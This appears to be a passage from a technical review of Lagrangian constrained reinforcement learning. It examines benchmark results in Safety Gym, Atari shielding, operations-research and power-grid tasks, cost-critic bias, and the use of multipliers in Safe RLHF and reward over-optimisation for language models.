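
The first was Safety Gym, where in 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained PPO, its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), Lagrangian versions of both, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO is more elaborate than a Lagrangian method. At each update it approximates the return and the cost near the current policy, computes a new multiplier, and solves for the best small step that should keep the cost under the limit. If the policy is already over the limit, it takes a step aimed only at lowering the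 cost.

The Lagrangian agents kept their costs close to the limit but lost much of the return. CPO achieved higher returns but usually ended over the limit, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations. Ray's coauthor Achiam had led the development of CPO two years earlier, so the comparison is unlikely to have been biased against it.

Lagrangian agents have since become the usual baseline in papers that propose a new safe method, including the next two.

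### An augmented Lagrangian agent on Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared a safety shield with an augmented Lagrangian baseline on five Atari games. The shielded agent and the baseline both build on DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on experience simulated with that model. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures. If fewer than 99% look safe, a backup policy trained only to minimise cost chooses the action instead.

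Each game has its own safety rule. In Enduro, a racing game, the car must not crash. In Seaquest, the submarine must not get hit, run out of oxygen or surface without a rescued diver. Each agent trained once on each game, for 10 million steps. The table gives total violations during training, with the best episode score in brackets.

| Game | DreamerV3, no constraint | Augmented Lagrangian | Shield |
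|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 (14,738) | 16,802 (19,832) | 12,638 (44,467) |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 (24) | 359,018 (24) | 66,248 (24) |
| Enduro | 167,933 (2,369) | 174,217 (2,365) | 132,147 (2,367) |
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 (97,000) | 567,559 (97,200) | 10,936 (117,200) |
| Seaquest | 73,641 (4,860) | 64,679 (1,940) | 40,147 (145,550) |

The augmented Lagrangian agent had fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in three games and more in two, including one-third more in Kung Fu Master. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the method may be more sensitive to tuning, but they don't test this or report tuning the agent. They used the default settings from LAMBDA, an earlier augmented Lagrangian agent with a world model, which were chosen for Safety Gym. All agents, including the shield, kept the same settings in every game as a test of robustness. The results show that one borrowed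 configuration did badly in several games, but showing that the method is sensitive to tuning would require comparing at least two.

The change of domain alone could have caused problems, because the Atari study assigns a cost of 10 to each violation, while Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each step in a hazard. In the toy problem, multiplying the cost by 10 has the same effect as making the step size 100 times larger.

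Each game was run only once, so chance is another possible explanation. IQN, an Atari agent that does not take costs into account, had fewer violations than the augmented Lagrangian agent in four of the five games. Differences between learning algorithms can evidently be as large as the effect of this penalty.

The limit on the discounted cost was about 9.1, with a discount factor of 0.997. If violations are spread evenly over a long episode and all of them count, this limit corresponds to violations in about 0.27% of steps. Plain DreamerV3 averaged 0.19% in Assault, already below that rate, so the constraint required little change there, and the 10% drop in violations may well be noise. In the other four games, the augmented Lagrangian agent averaged between 2 and 21 times the permitted rate. These are averages over training, and the study does not report whether the final policies met the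 limit.

### The same comparison in Safety Gym

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, moved the comparison to three Safety Gym tasks with camera input. The shield alone gave erratic returns. They suspect this happened because the policy kept steering towards a hazard and the shield kept braking.

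They therefore added a penalty on predicted cost to the policy's training, in three versions. The simplest gives cost a fixed weight of 1. The other two also shrink the reward signal for behaviour that looks unsafe, using either a probabilistic estimate of safety or the unsafe trajectories that the world model generates. The table gives average return at the end of training over five runs, with total violations in brackets.

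| Task | Frames | Augmented Lagrangian | Shield, simple penalty | Shield, probabilistic penalty | Shield, trajectory penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point goal, level 1 | 1 million | 19.2 (24,996) | 17.3 (9,354) | 17.8 (13,937) | 18.2 (10,766) |
| Point goal, level 2 | 1.5 million | 15.8 (52,157) | 10.6 (29,720) | 10.3 (30,673) | 9.2 (30,839) |
| Car goal, level 1 | 1 million | 11.2 (28,639) | 8.9 (11,423) | 5.9 (13,236) | 6.0 (14,500) |

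The shielded agent with the simple penalty had between 43% and 63% fewer violations than the augmented Lagrangian agent, which had the highest return on every task. Goodall and Belardinelli describe this as a trade-off and expect the shielded agents' returns to catch up with longer training. In runs of 10 million frames on the first task, the agent with the probabilistic penalty reached a return of 19.5, close to the augmented Lagrangian agent's 19.7. The agent with the simple penalty became unstable and ended at 16.6.

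This time the baseline's settings came from SafeDreamer, which was also developed on Safety Gym, so a change of domain cannot explain the result. Again, the researchers report no tuning of the baseline. They revised their own method when it performed erratically on these tasks but left the baseline at its defaults.

### A multiplier that barely moves

The baseline may have broken its limit so often because of its settings. As in the standard augmented Lagrangian, the penalty parameter (here μ) is also the step size for the multiplier λ. In the Safety Gym study, μ starts at 5 × 10⁻⁹, λ starts at 0.01, and the limit on the discounted cost is 1. That limit permits about 3 unsafe frames per 1,000, by the same calculation as for Atari.

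The paper gives the growth rule for μ as

μ ← max(μ^(1+σ), 1), with σ = 0.000001

Taken literally, this sets μ to 1 at the first update and keeps it there, so its starting value would have no effect. λ would then rise by several units at every update until the cost fell to the limit. That is hard to reconcile with an agent that had the highest return on all three tasks and averaged 25 unsafe frames per 1,000 on the first. More likely, the code multiplies μ by 1 + σ at each update and caps it at 1.

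On that reading, the multiplier hardly changes. DreamerV3's settings here imply roughly one update for every two frames, or 500,000 updates in a run of a million frames, and μ grows by only 65% over that run. An average of 25 unsafe frames per 1,000 corresponds to a discounted cost of about 8.3, which is 7.3 over the limit, so λ would rise from 0.01 to about 0.03. It would take nearly 7 million frames to reach 1, the weight that the simplest shielded agent had from the start. The shielded agents also counted each violation as a cost of 10 instead of 1, although the code rescales large cost returns, which may cancel part of that difference.

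The quadratic term would contribute even less, because it adds only μ times the violation to the weight on cost, which is less than a ten-millionth here. Although called an augmented Lagrangian, the baseline would then in practice be a plain Lagrangian method with a tiny step size. Its violations are therefore poor evidence about what a quadratic penalty can do.

In the Atari study, σ was ten times larger, so λ could grow much more, but mostly late in the run. The obvious check in both studies would have been to try several starting values of λ.

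### Factories, supply chains and power stations

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight algorithms from the OmniSafe library on planning problems from operations research, such as ordering stock for a supply chain, scheduling maintenance for compressors and deciding which power stations to run. Many of these problems mix continuous choices with yes-or-no decisions, and a small change in one action can make a whole schedule infeasible.

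The table gives the average cost over 10 test episodes for four of the algorithms. The cost limit is 25. TRPO-Lag is TRPO with a learned multiplier.

| Problem | CPO | TRPO-Lag | SAC-Lag | SAC with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 29.6 | 19.9 | 11,461 | 11,461 |
| Maintenance with random failures | 7.9 | 21.4 | 11,521 | 8,600 |
| Power station scheduling | 5.6 | 9.2 | 153 | 41.7 |
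| Grid with batteries | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 2,122 |
| Blending | 190 | 190 | 33,597 | 33,101 |
| Production, by resource | 71 | 71 | 80 | 83 |
| Production, by machine | 71 | 71 | 81 | 81 |

TRPO-Lag met the limit on five of the eight problems, more than any other algorithm. CPO met it on four, FOCOPS and two others on three each, SAC-Lag on two, and the PID version of SAC on one. Safety Gym also ranked TRPO-Lag above CPO, but here the difference comes from a single problem, where CPO's cost was 29.6.

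The gap between TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag is much larger, although both use a learned multiplier. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the replay buffer is the cause, because the stored costs come from older policies. SAC-Lag may also have failed for a simpler reason, by getting stuck on one behaviour, such as always choosing an extreme action. On the maintenance problem, SAC-Lag and the PID version had the same reward and cost to two decimal places, which is unlikely under two different rules for λ unless both policies got stuck on the same behaviour. If so, the multiplier's settings had little effect on the outcome.

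No algorithm met the limit on the last three problems. In the blending problem, reward and cost oscillated during training for some algorithms, which Ramanujam and colleagues attribute to abrupt changes in which actions are feasible. A conventional optimisation solver can solve the suite's deterministic problems while respecting every constraint, so the limits can be met.

A limit of 25 also means something different in each problem, so counting the problems solved ignores that the limits may not be equally strict. In one of the production problems, the cost includes 1 per step for each stock level out of bounds. In the maintenance problem, it includes the gap between supply and demand, plus a penalty that grows exponentially with the amount of maintenance left when the agent interrupts it.

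Such a count can be a poor measure of a policy's quality. In the inventory problem, all eight algorithms passed with a cost of zero, but their rewards ranged from −14,387 for SAC-Lag to 7,599 for CRPO.

### Running a power grid

In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built five power-system tasks that run entirely on a graphics processor. They trained Lagrangian agents on three of them, with five runs each and a cost limit of zero. With that limit, the violation can never be negative, so dual ascent can raise λ but never lower it.

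In the transmission task, an agent runs 54 generators as cheaply as possible without overloading the power lines. In the distribution task, an agent shifts and cuts electricity demand to reduce losses while keeping voltages within a safe band. In the third task, 12 batteries, solar panels and flexible loads each have their own agent. The table compares agents with and without the constraint. The last column gives the multiplier's learning rate divided by the policy's.

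| Task and measure | No constraint | Lagrangian | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: steps with an overload | 35.5% | 5.9% | 100 |
| Distribution: voltage violations per step | 0.0003 | 0.017 | 0.07 |
| 12 devices: unsafe steps per episode | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 12 devices, tighter voltage band in testing | 4.9 | 7.9 | 0.5 |

The ratio of the two rates varies about 1,500-fold between tasks, so the experiments do not test a single configuration across them. This variation suggests that the researchers found no single rate suitable for all three tasks, though they do not say how they chose the rates.

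The constraint clearly worked in the transmission task, where PPO-Lag had fewer overloads than PPO and no shortfalls in reserve capacity, which had affected 7% of steps under PPO. The daily operating cost rose from £1.58 million to £3.50 million. A simple rule that keeps every generator running had even fewer overloads, at 3.5%, but cost £4.34 million a day. PPO-Lag also used a smaller policy learning rate and a smaller entropy bonus than PPO, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

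The improvement is larger when measured by the size of the overloads. Their average total per episode fell by 99%, from 248 to 1.8, while the share of steps with an overload fell by 83%. The multiplier acts on total cost, so an agent gains most by removing the worst overloads first. The protection weakened under conditions the agent had not trained for. When Pan and colleagues cut line capacity to 85%, the share of steps with an overload rose to 15.6%.

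In the distribution task, PPO-Lag had about 50 times as many violations as PPO without a constraint, and higher losses (2.41 megawatt-hours against 1.94). Pan and colleagues explain that violations become rare early in training, which leaves the multiplier with a sparse signal, and that PPO-Lag then settles on overly conservative behaviour. A sparse signal could explain why the penalty helped little, but not why the agent ended up less safe than one with no penalty. The more likely reason is that reducing demand both lowers losses and keeps voltages up, so the agent that learned more about reward also became safer.

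The 12-device task barely tests the constraint. Under normal conditions, even a system with no control had no violations, so the agents had almost no violations to learn from. The tighter voltage band applied only in testing, so the Lagrangian agents could not train for it.

### What a pass or a fail measures

On the SafeOR-Gym maintenance problem, CRPO, which switches between improving the return and cutting the cost, ended with a cost of 25.56, about 2% over the limit. SAC-Lag ended with 11,461, more than 400 times the limit. Both count as failures, so a table of passes and failures doesn't show how much they differ.

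The strict rule is hardest to meet for methods that target a cost equal to the limit, as Lagrangian methods do. If such a method has an independent 50% chance of failing on each of the eight SafeOR-Gym problems, it has a 1 in 256 chance of passing them all. A method that leaves a margin below the limit can pass all eight.

That caution lowers the return. With a standard error of 4.5, as in the earlier 20-episode example, an agent needs a true cost of about 17.6 to pass 95% of the time, which reduces the return in the toy problem from 50 to 42. A designer who needs a cost below 25 may accept this and train with a lower limit. But a benchmark that gives every method a limit of 25 and then fails it at 25.1 is testing for a safety margin that isn't part of the stated limit.

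Reporting the average excess over the cost limit, with its uncertainty, would avoid most of this problem. The comparison of CSPO with eleven other methods partly does this by listing the costs themselves.

### What total violations measure

The two shielding studies count every violation during training. This measure suits a physical robot, but it does not show whether a Lagrangian method stayed within its limit, because the limit permits some violations. In the Atari study, an agent that stayed exactly at its limit from the first step would still have had about 27,000 violations in 10 million steps. The shield had fewer than that in Assault and Kung Fu Master, so the Lagrangian baseline could have beaten it there only by being safer than its limit required. In the other three games, the shield had more than 27,000 violations.

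In the Safety Gym study, every agent's total was far above the permitted 3,000 or so per million frames. The totals there mostly reflect how quickly each method learned to avoid hazards. The shield also has to learn this from experience, since its world model and backup policy both start untrained. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that it offers few guarantees early in training. But once the world model can predict a violation, the shield can immediately block the action that would cause it.

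The multiplier λ rises by η for each unit of violation, so the total excess cost before it reaches the right value is the distance it has to rise divided by η. In the toy problem, where the right value is 1, dual ascent from λ = 0 with η = 0.01 accumulates 100 units of excess cost. Halving η doubles the total to 200, and starting at λ = 1 reduces it to zero. Total violations therefore depend directly on the starting value and the step size, and both shielding studies took these settings from earlier work.

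## Causes of violation that tuning the multiplier does not remove

Changing λ's step size or starting value helps only if λ is updated using the true cost and some policy can meet the limit. Off-policy agents often rely on a critic that underestimates cost, and designers sometimes set a limit that no policy can meet. Even without these problems, a limit on average cost allows single episodes with very high cost, and λ cannot adjust to a cost before the agent incurs it.

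### Why a cost critic predicts too little

PPO-Lag updates λ from the measured cost of recent episodes. Some off-policy methods use the cost critic's prediction instead, so λ settles where the predicted cost equals the limit. If the critic underestimates the cost, the true cost settles above the limit whatever the step size for λ.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the underestimate of future cost to the training process. Whenever λ is positive, the policy learns to choose actions with a low predicted cost, and some predictions are low only because they are wrong. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each prediction is independently equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. Each prediction is right on average, but the lower of the two averages 8. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction is almost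 always 6.

The error then spreads, because the critic estimates the cost from one state using its own prediction for the next. At a discount factor of 0.99, an underestimate of 0.02 per step can build up to 2. A limit of 25 over a 1,000-step episode corresponds to a discounted cost of about 2.5, so λ could settle while the true cost is 80% over the limit.

Errors of this kind do less harm in a reward critic, because the policy can still improve as long as better actions get higher predictions. But the update to λ compares a predicted cost with a fixed limit, so the size of the prediction matters as well as the ranking.

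To measure the critic's bias, Wu and colleagues ran SAC-Lag's current policy for 100 test episodes at intervals during training and compared the discounted cost with the critic's prediction. On both tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the agent often broke the limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also reports the bias in on-policy methods, namely CPO and the PID multiplier. The PID method sets λ from measured costs, so the bias distorts which actions the policy avoids but does not shift the limit. To counter the bias, the paper's method remembers high-cost regions and adds an extra cost near them, so that the critic tends to overestimate cost where mistakes are most dangerous.

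### CAL

Wu and colleagues' own remedy, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), adds two things to SAC. The first is a margin for uncertainty. CAL trains four to six cost critics on the same data from different initial weights, and replaces the predicted cost with an upper confidence bound:

mean prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

With k = 0.5, their usual setting, predictions of 18, 20, 22 and 24 give a bound of about 22.1 instead of the mean of 21. Both the policy and λ use this bound, so the policy also learns to prefer actions on which the critics agree.

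The second addition is the full augmented Lagrangian term, which uses the bound instead of the measured cost. It damps oscillations in the policy, which keeps new data close to the behaviour the critics have to evaluate. As the critics' estimates move closer together, the margin shrinks and the policy can operate closer to the cost limit.

In the ablations, setting k = 0 removed the margin but kept the damping. Violations rose significantly, and on two of the tasks (PointButton2 and CarButton1) the agent never reached a policy within the limit. With the margin but no quadratic term, cost and return oscillated severely. Raising either setting too far reduced the return or slowed its growth. A designer could not tell from an excessive cost alone whether the margin or the damping was missing.

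Too little training does not explain the baselines' violations. CAL makes 20 gradient updates per environment step on most tasks, far more than usual. When Wu and colleagues gave the off-policy baselines more updates on two tasks, the baselines' returns improved but their constraint satisfaction did not.

CAL still needs tuning. Its penalty weight is 10 on most tasks but 100 for the ant and 1,000 for the half-cheetah and the humanoid. The margin can also fail, because critics trained on the same data can make the same error. Early in training, the bound overestimated the true cost for the hopper but not on PointButton2, where costs are sparse.

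Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a commercial advertising platform, where the bidding policy could change only once a week and had to meet each advertiser's target for return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL's violation rate was 17.3%, which was lower than the 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods but still far from reliable compliance.

CAL's results in later comparisons depend on whether the margin is switched on. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) used CAL as a baseline on ten tasks but switched the margin off on nine of them by setting k to zero. That comparison therefore provides little evidence about CAL's correction for underestimation.

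### Predicted costs below zero

Simsir and colleagues also describe a more extreme failure in SAC-Lag. Each step in their tasks has a cost of 0 or 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the true discounted cost must lie between 0 and 100. In one run, the cost critic's estimate reached about −800 and the return collapsed.

The policy minimises λ times the predicted cost, but SAC-Lag does not prevent that prediction from falling below zero. At λ = 1, a predicted cost of −800 counts as much as 800 points of return, and raising λ would make this false bonus larger. Simsir and colleagues fixed the problem by flooring the predicted cost at zero.

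The policy's own learning rate mattered just as much. On the Point goal task, SAC-Lag learned with a rate of 0.000005, but its return fell to about zero at 0.0003, the rate used for the running tasks. An agent that earns no return looks like one whose multiplier is too high, so a designer might spend many runs adjusting λ when the problem is the learning rate.

Comparing a discounted cost with an undiscounted limit can have the same effect as underestimating the cost. Simsir and colleagues note that the published code for ALGD, the diffusion method, converts the episode limit before comparing it with the critic's discounted estimate.

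### SGPC

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, concentrate on what happens after an off-policy agent gets under the limit. λ then falls, the reward dominates again, and the policy drifts back over the limit. Their method adds a second multiplier, μ, that does not fall. For each state in a training batch, it works as follows:

1. The algorithm generates small random variations of the policy's action, 15 for the running tasks and 63 for navigation.
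2. It picks the variation with the best combination of low predicted excess cost and small change, or keeps the original action if no variation is better.
3. It trains the policy towards the chosen action with weight μ.
4. It raises μ in proportion to the size of the change.

The chosen action is only a training target, and the agent still executes its own action. When the policy leaves the safe region again, μ is already high, so the correction takes effect immediately.

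Liu and colleagues compared the SAC version of SGPC with SAC-Lag on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, using 500 test episodes per method and task. SAC-Lag's average cost exceeded the limit on four tasks and reached 195 on the half-cheetah task. SGPC's highest average cost was 14.4, and its return was higher than SAC-Lag's on five tasks. Its average cost was at least 40% below the limit on every task, so part of its safety came from staying further below the limit than required. Removing only the pull towards the safer action raised SGPC's average cost on the Point goal task from 12.6 to 20.0.

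These results are evidence about oscillation more than about underestimation. SGPC corrects the critic by subtracting the difference between the critic's average prediction and the average discounted cost measured in the current epoch. This single number per batch can remove a uniform bias, but it does not show which actions have misleadingly low predictions. Liu and colleagues call the correction a heuristic, since the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time. They apply it when choosing the safer action but not when updating λ, and none of their ablations removes it. They did not compare SGPC with CAL.

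### Limits of zero

A designer who wants no violations may set the cost limit to zero. Dual ascent can then raise λ but never lower it, as in the power-grid tests, because costs are never negative. In the toy problem with η = 0.01, λ would be about 9 after 1,000 updates and about 91 after a million, and the cost would still be slightly above zero.

When the cost limit is zero, a multiplier that is too high is harmless in theory. Once λ exceeds its best value, the policy that maximises the Lagrangian has zero cost and the highest return that zero cost allows, and raising λ further does not change that policy. The harm occurs during training, because every accidental violation, including those caused by exploration, raises λ permanently. The policy's gradient then grows with λ or, in methods that divide by 1 + λ, the reward has less and less influence.

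Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, tested this with teams of simulated robots that had to avoid every collision. Their baseline was a multi-agent version of PPO-Lag, whose official code uses a learning rate of 0.0000001 for λ. At that rate λ hardly moves, so its starting value decided the outcome. When λ started at 1, the agents did the task well but often broke the constraint. When it started at 5, they were safe but did the task badly. The smallest learning rate at which the agents did not ignore safety was 0.003, and training at that rate was unstable.

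In a further test on one task, they constrained the worst violation in each episode instead of the sum.

| Learning rate for λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | unsafe policy |
| 0.2 | unstable training, poor task performance |
| 0.3 | unstable training, poor task performance |

λ kept rising throughout. By their definition the worst violation is negative in a safe episode, so λ was free to fall, and the arithmetic of a zero limit cannot explain this result. The test also covers only a threefold range of rates, so it does not rule out a workable value elsewhere.

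Def-MARL removes the multiplier. It sets a target z for the task cost (the negative of the reward) and trains the policy to minimise the larger of the worst safety violation and the amount by which the task cost exceeds z. Because no multiplier scales the gradient, the gradient does not grow during training. The policy receives z as an input, and at run time each robot picks the lowest z that its safety critic predicts to be safe.

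With the same settings on all eight tasks, Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious baselines and performed the tasks much better. It still depends on an accurate critic. On one task, 93.4% of robots stayed safe when no safety margin was added to the critic's prediction, and 100% did with the largest margin.

### Limits that no policy can meet

If the lowest attainable cost is above the limit, every update raises λ. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) shows that when each state has its own multiplier, the multiplier goes to infinity in any state from which no policy is safe. For example, no policy is safe for a robot that starts inside a hazard if the limit there is zero.

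A single multiplier behaves the same way. Suppose the safest possible policy has a cost of 30 and the limit is 25. With η = 0.01, λ rises by at least 0.05 per update and passes 25 within 500 updates. At that point, PPO-Lag gives the reward less than 4% of the weight. A smaller step size only delays this. A cap on λ preserves some learning from the reward, but the cost stays over the limit. The remedy is to raise the limit or change the task.

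### Limits on the average

The policy described earlier, with a cost of 250 in every tenth episode and zero in the rest, has the same average cost as one with a cost of 25 in every episode. If the two policies also have equal returns, they have the same Lagrangian at every λ, so no multiplier setting can make training favor the steadier one. A lower limit may reduce the severe episodes along with the average, but it does not target them.

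Costs vary widely between episodes in practice. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the Point goal task, SAC-Lag's average cost was 21.3, within the limit, with a standard deviation of 24.4. The standard deviation reflects differences between five trained policies as well as between episodes. As a rough guide, if episode costs followed an exponential distribution with that average, 31% of episodes would exceed 25 and 1% would exceed 98.

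*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines such episodes, using 40 test runs of one trained policy per task. On the navigation tasks, the tenth of episodes with the highest cost accumulated violations over much of their length, so a single accident does not explain their high cost.

A stricter constraint has to replace the average with something else. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the strictest version for a whole episode, which requires the total discounted cost to stay within the limit with probability 1:

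P[ Σ_t γ^t·c_t ≤ d ] = 1

*Saute RL* (2022) gives the policy its remaining cost allowance as an input. A robot with 1 of its 25 units left can then take a long detour that it would not take with 20 left. An ordinary policy cannot tell these cases apart because it has no record of past costs. The approach has its own difficulties, however, and PPOSauté, which uses it, gave erratic results in CRAX.

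A milder option is to constrain the mean cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. WCSAC, an off-policy method, does this by learning the variance of the cost as well as its average. Wu and colleagues found this learned variance to be less stable than the disagreement between several critics.

A limit of zero also closes the gap, because a non-negative cost can average zero only if it is practically always zero. *AutoCost* (2023) points out that such a limit amounts to requiring safety in every state. However, a zero limit causes its own training problems.

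### Costs that come before the penalty

λ changes only after the agent has collected some costs. With PPO-Lag's usual batch of 20 episodes, an untrained policy with a cost of 60 and a limit of 25 incurs 700 units of excess cost before the first update. That number is the same for every step size and starting value, and for a PID multiplier too. Even a high starting λ affects behaviour only once the policy has learned from the first batch.

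Later violations depend on tuning, but the delay never disappears. Simsir and colleagues update λ only when an episode ends. They needed a step size of 0.1 for the swimmer, whose episodes always run to full length, and 0.002 for the hopper. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that policies often violate the constraint before reaching a solution, even where proofs guarantee that the final policy meets it.

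A designer who cannot accept early violations needs a method designed to satisfy the constraint throughout learning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions and with high probability, every policy the agent executes during learning has an expected cost within the limit. Individual episodes can still exceed the limit because the constraint applies to the average cost.

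### Telling these causes from poor tuning

A badly chosen step size makes λ oscillate, or rise so slowly that it has not reached a workable value when training ends. Several other failures produce similar plots of average cost and return.

| What the designer observes | Possible cause | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| λ is steady and below any cap, but the measured cost is over the limit | the critic predicts too little cost, or the limit is in the wrong units | compare the critic's prediction with the discounted cost of about 100 test episodes |
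| λ rises throughout training | the limit is zero or out of reach | train an agent only to minimise cost, and compare its cost with the limit |
| The return collapses | the cost critic has diverged, or the policy's learning rate is too high | check for predictions outside the possible range, then vary the policy's learning rate with λ fixed |
| The average is within the limit, but some episodes are severe | the limit applies to the average | record every episode's cost and report the mean of the worst tenth |
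| Violations are frequent early on and rare later | λ responds after the fact | count the violations before the first update separately |

If the cost-only agent gets under the limit, the limit is attainable. Its failure would not show that the limit is unattainable, because the fault may lie in how the agent was trained.

Some results described earlier need these checks before anyone attributes them to the multiplier. SAC-Lag's cost of more than 11,000 on the SafeOR-Gym maintenance problem could come from a faulty critic or a policy learning rate that is too high. The power-grid results could be due to the limit of zero rather than a poor learning rate. Published logs often lack the data needed to answer such questions. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* notes that OmniSafe's logs omit the costs of individual episodes, so nobody can reconstruct the worst tenth of episodes from them.

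## The same penalty in training language models

A language model can also be treated as a policy. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. PPO then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version. It equals a weight β times the KL divergence between the two, which measures how much their probability distributions differ.

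A detailed answer to a request for help with a crime can score well for helpfulness. Some researchers therefore train a separate cost model to score harm, and use a multiplier λ to hold the average cost under a limit, as in PPO-Lag. *BeaverTails*, a paper about a safety dataset, applied this method to a small model, Alpaca-7B, in July 2023. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave the full account three months later in *Safe RLHF* (a separate paper from the one on APPO).

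### Safe RLHF step by step

The method starts by having annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. Annotators then rank the responses to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other more often on these separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

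The reward model learns from rankings alone, so only differences between its scores have a meaning. A limit needs a fixed zero point, which the cost model gets from the safety labels. For a pair in which response w is more harmful than response l, its training loss is

−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w·C_w) − log σ(s_l·C_l)

Here C is the predicted cost, s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term trains the model to rank responses, and the other two push the predicted cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones.

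Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but found this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. PPO uses the combined advantage (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ), as in PPO-Lag. They put half of the KL penalty in the reward and half in the cost, so that after the division by 1 + λ its strength is the same for every λ. The multiplier follows the rule

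ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·g

where α is the step size and g is a moving average of the cost minus the limit. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes the speed of λ depend on its current value, since each update changes λ by about α·λ²·g. With α = 0.01 and a steady violation of 1, λ needs about 50 updates to rise from 1 to 2 and about 900 to rise from 0.1 to 1. Ordinary dual ascent would need 100 and 90. If λ has fallen low during a safe period, it will therefore respond slowly to new harm.

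Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds and changed the multiplier's settings between them.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The limit of −3 leaves a safety margin, because the boundary between safe and unsafe is at zero. Rounds 2 and 3 use the same α, but the first update in round 3 changes λ four times as much for a given violation, because λ starts twice as high.

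Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the model after round 3. The final model's Elo ratings, which are based on pairwise comparisons, were also 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. These gains cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also brought newly labelled data and retrained reward and cost models, and from round 2 the researchers added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the previous model.

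The comparison with fixed weights isolates the multiplier's effect better. Dai and colleagues trained models on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced, but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did, as judged by GPT-4. The grid is coarse, with no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The fixed-weight formula also lacks the division by 1 + ν, so as written, the KL penalty is far weaker relative to the cost at ν = 100 than at ν = 1, which may account for part of the difference.

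### Stopping before a reward model misleads

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so if training keeps raising its score, the responses get worse past some point. This is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of human raters.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used multipliers to stop at that point. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality measures stood in for human ratings. They first trained on each reward alone and recorded the reward level at which this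 average began to fall, which they call the proxy point. Because the rewards are correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the two separate proxy points.

Their most successful version treats the rewards as constraints instead of maximizing them. The model has to stay as close as possible to its starting version while each reward equals its proxy point. Because each constraint is an equality, its multiplier can turn negative and push the reward back down. This version ended with a higher quality score than PPO with fixed weights, even though those weights were the best from 10 runs, the same number the researchers had used to find the proxy points. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the proxy points 10% too high or too low reduced quality, so the designer still has to find them accurately.

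The multipliers also needed adjustments. Moskovitz and colleagues kept them between −1 and 1 with tanh, a smooth squashing function, and used little momentum in the optimiser, because otherwise the multipliers stayed high for too long after the model had met a constraint. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a learned reward model, found that tanh itself caused this delay, and replaced it with a simple cut-off at −1 and 1.

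### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

A limit on average cost allows occasional severe violations, and Safe RLHF's signed cost makes this worse. The Point robot's cost cannot go below zero, but a language model's very safe answer can have a negative cost, which can offset the positive cost of a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, two responses with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although the second response is unsafe.

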